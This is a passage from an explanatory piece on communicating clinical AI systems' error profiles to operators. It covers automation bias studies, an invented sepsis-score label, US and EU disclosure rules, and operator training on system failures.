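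A statement for operators should describe one kind of case in terms of something they can see. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors may look random to a person who can't see the features the system uses. Software updates can also make an operator's understanding of the system's errors out of date. In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a system can make the human and the AI perform worse as a team if it introduces errors in cases where people have learned to trust it. After an update, operators most need to hear about those cases.

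A hospital can tell operators where the AI tends to fail, whereas Marvin's players had to discover that boundary by losing money. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports experiments with 225 participants who judged fake reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds with an AI's help. Some participants saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could raise accuracy, both because people caught more of the AI's failures and because they relied on it more when it was more accurate than they were. Trust ratings did not change significantly.

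The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct the answer once they knew it was wrong. If an AI confuses two similar birds, a warning about them is little use to someone who can't tell them apart either.

### Why an explanation can raise trust too far

The central difficulty emerged in three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003). Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer.

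At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

A likely reason is that people take an unexplained error as evidence that the whole machine is unreliable, but see an explained one as an understandable exception. This is welcome if the system is good. But a student who knows why an aid might err may still not know how often it errs or whether it has erred on the slide in front of them, and much the same explanation could accompany a good aid or a poor one.

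Something similar, though harmless, seems to have happened with the prostate system. It sometimes divided a single gland in two and marked only one half as cancerous, which no pathologist would do. Cai and colleagues explained that the system had learned to match visual patterns and did not use any knowledge of biology. After this explanation, some pathologists found its odd errors less startling, and one said they would have trusted its grades less without the background information. Some extra trust was justified because the system improved their grading, but the manufacturer of a bad system could use the same explanation to reassure its customers.

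An explanation should therefore never give only the cause of an error. Telling a nurse that "the score can be too low when blood results are missing" sounds candid, but may make the nurse more comfortable with the score. The explanation becomes useful when it also gives an error rate and an action, such as ignoring a low score until the results arrive.

### Disclaimers and disclosed limitations

Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings directly. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 people online and showed them examples of a chatbot answering health questions. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about risks in health care, and one group in each pair also read how language models produce such errors.

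The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, a moderate effect. If trust is roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of the disclaimer group trusted the chatbot more than the average card reader did. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones did. But on average the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the chatbot. Confidence was higher among people who knew more about AI and lower among those who least enjoyed analytical thinking.

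Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no warning. Zhou and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their decisions about relying on the chatbot, but their answers don't measure whether those decisions were good. The result does show that a warning can lower trust in general without making people feel any better able to choose when to trust.

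In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 AI assessments of individual skin marks to 418 people in the UK. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result. Four groups got introductions with no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group got one of each and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result, even though the skin was the same.

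The researchers then measured calibration, meaning how closely people's ratings matched the system's real performance. Only the disclosed limitation reliably affected it, and only in ratings of single cases, not of the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases people saw explained substantially more of the variation than the introduction they had read. Calibration also did not steadily improve with practice. Participants weren't shown the true diagnoses, so unlike Marvin's players, they had no results to learn from.

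The limitation was also hard to use, because nobody can tell by looking at a photograph whether a slight rotation would have changed the score. A statement like "the system often fails when hair covers the mark", if true, would give people something to look for.

Neither experiment tested clinicians, and the students, game players and bird-watchers in the earlier ones weren't acting as clinicians either. Unlike these participants, a physician who doubts a result can examine the patient or order a test, so a specific warning is probably more useful to them than to someone at home with a chatbot. Clinicians also see many other warnings. The Dutch clinicians thought that colleagues would probably not read a disclaimer, or would forget it while using the system. Medical training doesn't guarantee much knowledge of AI, so the differences that Zhou and colleagues found between people may well exist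 among clinicians too.

The closest clinical evidence on general cautions comes from the Australian prescribing experiment. The researchers told medical students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, but the students still often followed wrong alerts.

### Comparing the options

A statement that applies equally to every output can't help anybody decide which outputs to doubt. This finding should also hold for clinicians, whatever their training, because it follows from arithmetic.

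Suppose a system is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of its 100 errors occur among the 100 patients who have recently had surgery. A clinician working alone would be right for 800 of the 1,000, with errors spread evenly across patients. A clinician who accepts every system output is right 900 times. If a disclaimer leads the clinician to override the system in a random tenth of cases, the total falls to 890 (0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 800). If the clinician instead follows a rule to override the system only for the surgical patients, the number of overrides is still 100, but the total rises to 940 (860 from the system and 80 from the clinician).

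Real clinicians don't doubt at random, so a disclaimer may do better than this. The rule can also do worse. Its effect on the share of correct decisions is

gain = g × (h − s),

where g is the share of patients in the named group, h the clinician's accuracy in that group and s the system's. Here it is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04, or 40 patients in 1,000. If clinicians are even worse than the system with these patients, the gain is negative, and the rule should call for a test or a specialist instead of the clinician's own judgement.

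The rule also misses 40 errors among the other 900 patients. Operators who hear about one weakness may assume the system is safe everywhere else, so any explanation of the rule should include the error rate for the remaining patients (about 4% here).

The sepsis score from the three Boston hospitals shows how the options differ in wording:

| Option | Example | What a nurse can do with it |
|---|---|---|
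| General disclaimer | "The score can be wrong. Use your clinical judgement." | Doubt every result equally |
| Overall accuracy | "The score is right for 87% of patients." | Form a general opinion of the score |
| List of limits | "Performance varies with age and with the available data." | Suspect some results, without knowing whether they are too high or too low |
| Rule naming the failing cases | "In patients under 34, no alert does not rule out sepsis." | Keep looking for sepsis in patients whom the score tends to miss |

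The rule is the best choice whenever the error profile contains a pattern that operators can recognise. If the errors look random, no rule can describe them accurately, and operators have to make do with error rates and routine checks, or with a reliable signal of doubt about each recommendation. Overall accuracy is more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the system than to anyone treating a patient.

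A list of limits is useful when its entries are precise. Mingels mentions INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. When researchers applied it to decisions about first treatment, it gave inadequate recommendations. A specific warning such as "Do not use this tool to choose the first treatment" might have helped, but a general one such as "Use only as intended" wouldn't have helped much.

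### Cutting the profile down

The simplest test for each finding in the profile is to ask what an operator would do differently after hearing it. If nobody can answer, the finding can go into a reference document or the label, where the law may require it anyway. The Dutch clinicians favoured this kind of layering, with a short summary first and details on demand, because some wanted the background and few had time to read it.

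Developers may need help answering questions about their models. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project what information the model received, the engineer replied "images and metadata". They then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model didn't receive, and the engineer gave a much more specific answer, that the model had no information about how the disease had progressed over time. A physician who knows this can check the history before accepting the result.

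Of the remaining findings, misses should usually come first. The pathologists reacted far more strongly to missed tumours than to false positives, because they would review a false positive anyway but nothing would alert them to a missed tumour. The order may differ by ward. At the Boston hospitals, staff caring for young adults most need to know about missed sepsis, while staff on a geriatric ward most need to know that about six in seven flagged patients over 69 did not have sepsis. If each ward has its own summary, staff don't have to remember both findings.

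Suppose the manufacturer's draft contains this warning:

> Performance may vary across patient populations. Use with caution in younger patients.

It leaves open who counts as young, whether the score tends to be too high or too low, and what caution would involve. The Boston results support a better version:

> Patients under 34 may have sepsis even when there is no alert. In our tests, the score missed more than half of the sepsis cases in this age group. If you suspect an infection, assess the patient as if there were no score.

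The new version uses the loose figure "more than half" because 54 cases can't support much more precision. It gives no cause because the study didn't establish one, and a guess might only reassure people.

Some clinicians will object to the age limit. One clinician in the Dutch interviews argued that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests, and that such judgements should be left to clinicians. That is a good reason not to block the score for a whole age group, but the warning is just as useful, because it describes how the score has performed in patients of a certain age, and a physician can't tell from a young patient's general fitness whether the score has missed an infection.

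## Writing the label and meeting the law

The chosen statements about errors must be written down, because staff forget what they hear at a launch meeting and people who join later never hear it. They usually go in a label, a short document about the system that operators can open while they use it. Regulators also have views on what a manufacturer must disclose, and in the United States those views changed sharply in October 2026.

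### The Model Facts label

The best-known design comes from Duke University in North Carolina. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed "Model Facts", a one-page label for clinicians who make decisions with the help of a machine-learning model. It is meant to show them how and when to use the model's output, and how and when not to. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of the Duke team's methods, compares it to the product information on food and drugs and lists its main parts:

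- the model's name, locale and version
- a summary
- the mechanism that calculates the risk score
- validation and performance
- uses and directions
- warnings

The locale and version matter because an error rate only holds for one version in one place. Warnings from version 2 of the Epic sepsis score, for instance, were right about twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan. A manufacturer can therefore draft most of a label, but the hospital has to fill in the error rates from its own cases.

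The label can describe the mechanism very briefly. Operators mainly need to know which inputs the score uses and how often it recalculates, so that they notice when an input is missing or out of date.

Warnings take the most thought, because some of the worst uses of a model aren't reflected in its error rates. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes an earlier one-page fact sheet for a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The sheet warns against using the score to decide who gets priority for intensive care or to limit anyone's care.

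The reason is that the model was trained on data from patients who had received treatment. In an older study, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The low-risk prediction was correct as long as they kept getting that care. If a hospital had used the low score to send them to an ordinary ward, it would have taken away the treatment that made the score low.

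The fact sheet's developers saw the need for it after talking to end users about how the output might affect their decisions. Anyone drafting a label can do the same with little effort by asking a few nurses and physicians what they would do with a high score and with a low one, then writing a warning for each dangerous answer.

Sendak and colleagues' paper proposes the label but doesn't test whether clinicians make better decisions with it. A one-page label full of general cautions would probably achieve as little as any other disclaimer.

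### A label for an invented sepsis score

Suppose a hospital has checked a sepsis score on 12,000 adult admissions, and 480 of the patients developed sepsis. The score gave a warning in 1,500 admissions. It was right in 300 of them and missed the other 180 patients with sepsis. Two patterns emerged when the hospital broke these totals down:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in the first 24 hours after surgery | 20 of 400 right (5%) |
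| All other warnings | 280 of 1,100 right (25%) |
| Sepsis in patients on drugs that suppress the immune system | 42 of 60 missed (70%) |
| Sepsis in all other patients | 138 of 420 missed (33%) |

The label for operators might then read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name, place and version | Ward Sepsis Score 2.3, adult wards, Hillside Hospital |
| Use | Prompts you to check an adult inpatient for sepsis. It does not diagnose sepsis. |
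| How it works | Recalculates every hour from age, temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood count. |
| If there is a warning | About 1 warning in 4 is right. In the first 24 hours after surgery, only 1 in 20 is right. Examine the patient before starting sepsis treatment, and do so promptly. |
| If there is no warning | The score misses about 1 in 3 patients with sepsis. If you suspect an infection, assess the patient as if there were no score. |
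| Known failing cases | In patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, the score misses more than half of sepsis cases. Do not take the absence of a warning as reassurance. |
| Do not use | For children or maternity patients. Before the first blood count is back. To withhold antibiotics or to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. |
| Last check | September 2026, on admissions from January to June 2026. Next check due March 2027, or after any software update if that comes first. |
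| Report an error | Clinical safety desk |

The label leaves out the overall rates on purpose. One warning in five was right overall, but that figure is too high for patients just out of surgery and too low for everyone else. The label also leaves out the overall accuracy of 88.5%, which would mislead readers because a score that never gave a warning would have been right 96% of the time.

"More than half" is deliberately loose, like the wording of the warning about patients under 34, and the label again leaves out the cause. The score may well fail because drugs that suppress the immune system can hide a fever, but an operator can follow the instruction without knowing that.

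The label gives the date of the last check because an update can change the error rates. If nobody has repeated the check by March 2027, the hospital should mark the figures as out of date.

A purchasing or safety committee also needs the full counts, the definition of sepsis, and details of any excluded patients, the training data and the monitoring plan. These belong in a second document. The clinicians Mingels interviewed wanted such information inside the software, so the short label should open from the score and link to the longer document.

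### The US rule that came and went

US regulators wrote their own disclosure requirement, which is about to expire. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

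In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1. It required developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users access to 31 "source attributes", which are facts about how the tool was built, tested and maintained. Compliance began on 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

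Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the end of the rule, summarises what the attributes covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data, validation and performance, and the plan for monitoring it. People usually called this information a model card. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

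ONC published HTI-5, its proposal to drop all these requirements, in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025 and finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attributes remain compulsory until then.

Developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or follow the certification rules on managing a tool's risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change is part of a wider cut in which ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

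### Why ONC dropped the cards, and who objected

The summary of ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), gives its general aims as less burden, more flexibility for developers and providers, and support for innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons specific to the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

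In *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment commentary that welcomes the change, Gayed (2026) adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost. The health department expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers every criterion cut or revised, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Some argued that the cards' real readers had always been hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, rather than clinicians at the bedside. In a February 2026 comment letter, the LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), a group concerned with long-term and post-acute care, wanted model cards kept for "algorithm governance and safety". The California Attorney General's Office (2026) also objected, and compared the cards to a nutrition label. TechTarget reports that WEDI,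 a health IT industry group, opposed revising the decision-support requirements as well.

ONC's observation and the objection can both be true. A committee may read a card before buying a tool, then again a year later to compare it with the tool's results. Those two readings could matter a great deal but would barely affect a count of how often clinicians open cards during care. The low readership does show that a long list of attributes is a poor way to reach a nurse on a night shift, but it isn't evidence against a short label with four error rates and an instruction beside each.

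The strongest argument against ONC's decision comes from another part of the same rule. ONC had also proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but, according to Gayed, changed its mind because providers objected. They warned that they would have to check for themselves whether software had these protections, and small and rural providers feared they had too little bargaining power to get them into a contract. Error information raises the same difficulty. A large university hospital can refuse to buy a sepsis score without validation data, but a small rural hospital may have to take what it is offered and has fewer patients with whom to test the score on its own.

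Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the way a vendor explains its AI is a design choice that can be left to the market. That argument is reasonable for the layout of a screen but much less convincing for the facts it shows, since a hospital can't work out from the software what data the developer trained it on or which patients the developer left out of its tests.

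The FDA's device review doesn't close the gap either, because it doesn't cover many of the tools inside health records. Nonalgorithmic points out that the only federal safeguard left for those tools is the rule against discrimination.

HTI-5 doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model card. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. Hospitals could usefully also demand the counts behind every performance figure and permission to run the system silently on their own patients before it goes live, since both bear directly on errors.

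### Usability testing in the final rule

Another certification criterion, safety-enhanced design, requires developers to consider users when designing functions that affect patient safety. This matters because a developer can disclose every known error but present the information so badly that operators misread it. ONC confirmed in a Federal Register correction (2024) that it meant the criterion to cover decision-support interventions.

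The December 2025 proposal would have removed the safety-enhanced design requirement, as Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* noted. The final rule appears to have kept it in a weaker form. Pennic writes that ONC "held the line on usability and quality management baselines". Gayed, citing Pennic's article, writes that developers now attest to safety-enhanced design instead of carrying out summative tests, which are formal tests of the finished product with users. If so, a buyer can no longer assume that certification comes with test results, and should ask the developer for them.

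### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA regulates decision-support software only if it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals isn't a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
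3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion and is therefore a device. For software that works from the patient's record, people often disagree about whether it meets the fourth criterion.

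The FDA issued revised guidance on these criteria in January 2026. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. All of this would fit naturally on a Model Facts label.

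In its guidance, the FDA gives automation bias as a reason for caution. A clinician who has to act within minutes can't stop to review the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to follow it without checking, so software for urgent decisions is hard to fit under the exemption. In the 2022 version, the FDA also objected to software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias. Under the 2026 version, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

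The fourth criterion is limited as a safeguard against errors because it concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, not whether they will. The Australian medical students could check every alert against a drug reference, but many still followed incorrect alerts.

The basis of a recommendation is also different from its error rate. A physician in Leuven could see why the software had issued an anticoagulant alert, but not how often such alerts were wrong.

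The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for AI software that counts as a medical device. It recommends labelling that describes the model's inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limitations, and it includes an example model card. Such guidance isn't binding even when final, but reviewers use it, so a manufacturer should check for a final version before preparing a submission.

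### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union put comparable duties into law with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. It also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may perform worse or create a risk to health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for specific groups of people and help users to interpret the output. The sepsis label above would meet part of this duty, but it lacks other required information, such as details of cybersecurity, maintenance and computing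 resources, which belongs in the longer document.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

On this last point, a warning that describes the kinds of patients for whom the system fails would be more useful to an overseer than a general caution about over-reliance. It also fits Article 13's requirement to describe foreseeable circumstances.

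The act as adopted applies these duties to the listed systems, such as emergency triage, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text of the act, which incorporates any amendments.

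### What jurors make of an error rate

A 2025 experiment suggests that a written error rate can protect a physician in court, though hospitals and clinicians may worry that it will be used against them. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

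Participants blamed the radiologist more often when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with half when it had also missed it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate, which tended to reduce the blame, particularly in the brain-bleed case. A radiologist who dismissed a positive finding looks less careless if half of the system's positive findings are false.

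That figure is one minus the positive predictive value. On the invented sepsis label, three in four ordinary warnings are false, and a jury that knew this might be more understanding of a nurse who examined the patient and overrode an alert. But the participants only read a short case online. They didn't deliberate as a jury would or hear lawyers argue over what the number meant. A label could also count against a clinician who ignored it, for instance by treating the absence of a warning as reassurance in a patient on drugs that suppress the immune system.

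## Training operators on the system's errors

A label helps only if operators remember it or open it when they need it. Training lets them see the system's errors before a patient's care depends on the answer. A general course on AI is the easiest training to organise, but there is little evidence that it keeps operators from being misled by a particular wrong answer.

### What a general AI course leaves undone

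In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a now-old language model. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

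Physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

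The same errors might have misled the physicians just as badly if they had come from a colleague or a textbook, but the trial had no group to test this. It also had no group that worked without advice. The control group had good advice on all six cases, so a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than the controls. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect missing help rather than harm from bad advice.

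Nor was there an untrained group, so nobody can tell from this trial whether the 20 hours helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation. What Qazi and colleagues did establish is that physicians with this training still performed much worse when the recommendations contained errors. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians.)

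If wrong information misleads physicians regardless of its source, a course for them needs to include practice in checking claims against the patient, which a lecture on how language models work won't provide.

Operators need to learn when to accept the system's advice as well as when to doubt it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians kept a right answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, and accepted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time when their own was wrong. A course that taught only doubt would probably help physicians keep more of their right answers but lead them to reject more corrections. That would do more harm than good in this study, because physicians changed their answers for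 the better nearly five times as often as for the worse. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was the more common failure and did more damage.

### Why patient outcomes teach so little

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether operators learn about a system's errors on the job, by seeing what happens to their patients. It reports two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

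The classification did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated, out of 30 | Expected recoveries among those treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
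|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 17 | 12 | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, and so saw more of them recover after taking it. In the first experiment they left only about three of those patients untreated, which gave them almost nothing to compare the recoveries with. Following the label therefore made it harder for them to discover that it was wrong. The ratings fit this explanation, since physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for those patients. However, Vinas and colleagues caution that the design can't prove the cause.

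Real physicians know much more about a patient than one label. The participants also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI system, and may have assumed that someone had. But real outcomes often take days to appear and have many causes, so it may be even harder to learn the system's errors on a ward.

The players who worked with Marvin, the assembly-line AI, learned its simpler errors, but they saw after every round whether its answer had been right. A patient's recovery doesn't show whether a clinical system was right, because some patients recover without treatment and others stay ill despite it. Training therefore has to include the correct answer for each case and a plain statement of whether the system got it right.

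Prompt feedback on individual decisions can change clinicians' habits in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that flagged clinicians' likely mistakes during the visit. Over time, clinicians who received these alerts made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. They were learning about their own errors, not the tool's. Those who left the most serious alerts unresolved began making more mistakes again towards the end of the study.

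### Practising on real failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing a system's failures during training helps operators. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid's output by opening gauges and graphs.

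The researchers warned every student that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

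| Failure during the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also met misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Second miss | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

The warning alone had little effect. The students who had only been warned became almost as alert as the others after the first miss in the test, but on a ward that miss would have involved a real patient.

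The last row matters most for planning a session. Practice with misses made students look for faults when the aid was silent, but it didn't make them check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same group, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't search for faults more when the aid was silent. A sepsis session that contains only false alarms would therefore probably leave nurses unprepared for missed cases.

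The 2008 experiment analysed only 23 students, but the group found that practice had a similar benefit in a larger experiment. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task and again told them always to check the aid's diagnosis. Half of them received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

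The early failure also reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust rose, students who had seen the failure kept opening about 97% of the readings they needed until the end of the session, compared with 92% among the others. The loss of trust was temporary in this experiment, which may reassure hospitals worried that showing staff a system's errors will put them off using it.

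Reichenbach and colleagues looked at why 11 students had followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't opened all the readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four reported that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was clearly too low. Telling operators to check isn't enough if they can open a reading without taking it in, so a trainer should ask them what they found.

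In a well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on both Berlin experiments, in which practice with failures reduced errors considerably, but some students still made them. These findings are compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

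The benefit is less certain to carry over to hospitals. The students took the test on the same day they encountered the failures, so nobody knows whether the effect would last for months. They had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and could usually find the right answer once they checked. An operator who suspects a wrong answer needs an equally good way to check it, such as an examination or a blood test.

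### Choosing the lessons

An hour of training has room for only a few kinds of error. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method for choosing them. It looks for groups of cases where people use an AI system badly and teaches a rule for each group. It works as follows:

1. **Record what people do now.** Some people answer a set of cases alone, then answer cases with the AI's help but no lessons. For each case, the researchers need the correct answer, the AI's answer, the human answer and whether people tend to rely on the AI.
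2. **Find groups of similar cases.** Software turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then searches for a group in which a single instruction, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors. The group can't be too small or too large, and the same instruction should suit most of its cases. The search then repeats to find further groups.
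3. **Describe each group in words.** A language model reads 15 cases from inside the group and 5 from outside, and writes a description. The software finds an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the model revises its wording to account for them. In one example, "the highway during the night" became a clear and uncongested highway at night, because the first version had overlooked the absence of cars.
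4. **Introduce the system.** Learners try a few cases alone. They then read a card with the AI's inputs, outputs and training data, its average accuracy and that of people, and its accuracy on some groups of cases.
5. **Teach one group at a time.** The learner answers a typical case with the AI's output on the screen, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. Only then does the learner see the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that group, and more examples.
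6. **Repeat the failed lessons.** Learners go back over every lesson in which they gave a wrong answer.

In the second step, the value of a lesson depends on people's present habits as well as on the AI's errors. For a group of cases N,

gain = Σ (error under the present habit − error under the rule),

where the sum runs over all cases in N. A hospital can estimate this without special software. The invented sepsis score at Hillside Hospital missed 42 of the 60 sepsis cases among patients on drugs that suppress the immune system. If a review of the charts found that staff had recognised 12 of those 42 in time without the score, a perfectly effective lesson could help with the other 30. If staff had recognised 40, the lesson could help with only two, and the time would be better spent on another error.

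Telling operators the rule also matters. In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, learners had to describe the groups themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the full method on online participants with two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred road pictures, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model.

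| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with the traffic lights but not with the exam questions. Everyone read the introductory card, so the improvement came from something in the lessons, though it is less clear what. Another group never saw a rule and practised with feedback on cases chosen by a different method. They scored 80.4%, too close to either of the other groups for a firm conclusion.

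For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues suspect that people already had enough information to decide when to rely on the AI. The AI was far more accurate than they were, and its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty when it lacked the answer. Lessons are probably most useful when operators and the system are about equally accurate overall but fail on different cases. Their quality also depends on the data used to create them, since a wrong rule would teach operators to make new mistakes.

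### Clinical experience is a different kind of training

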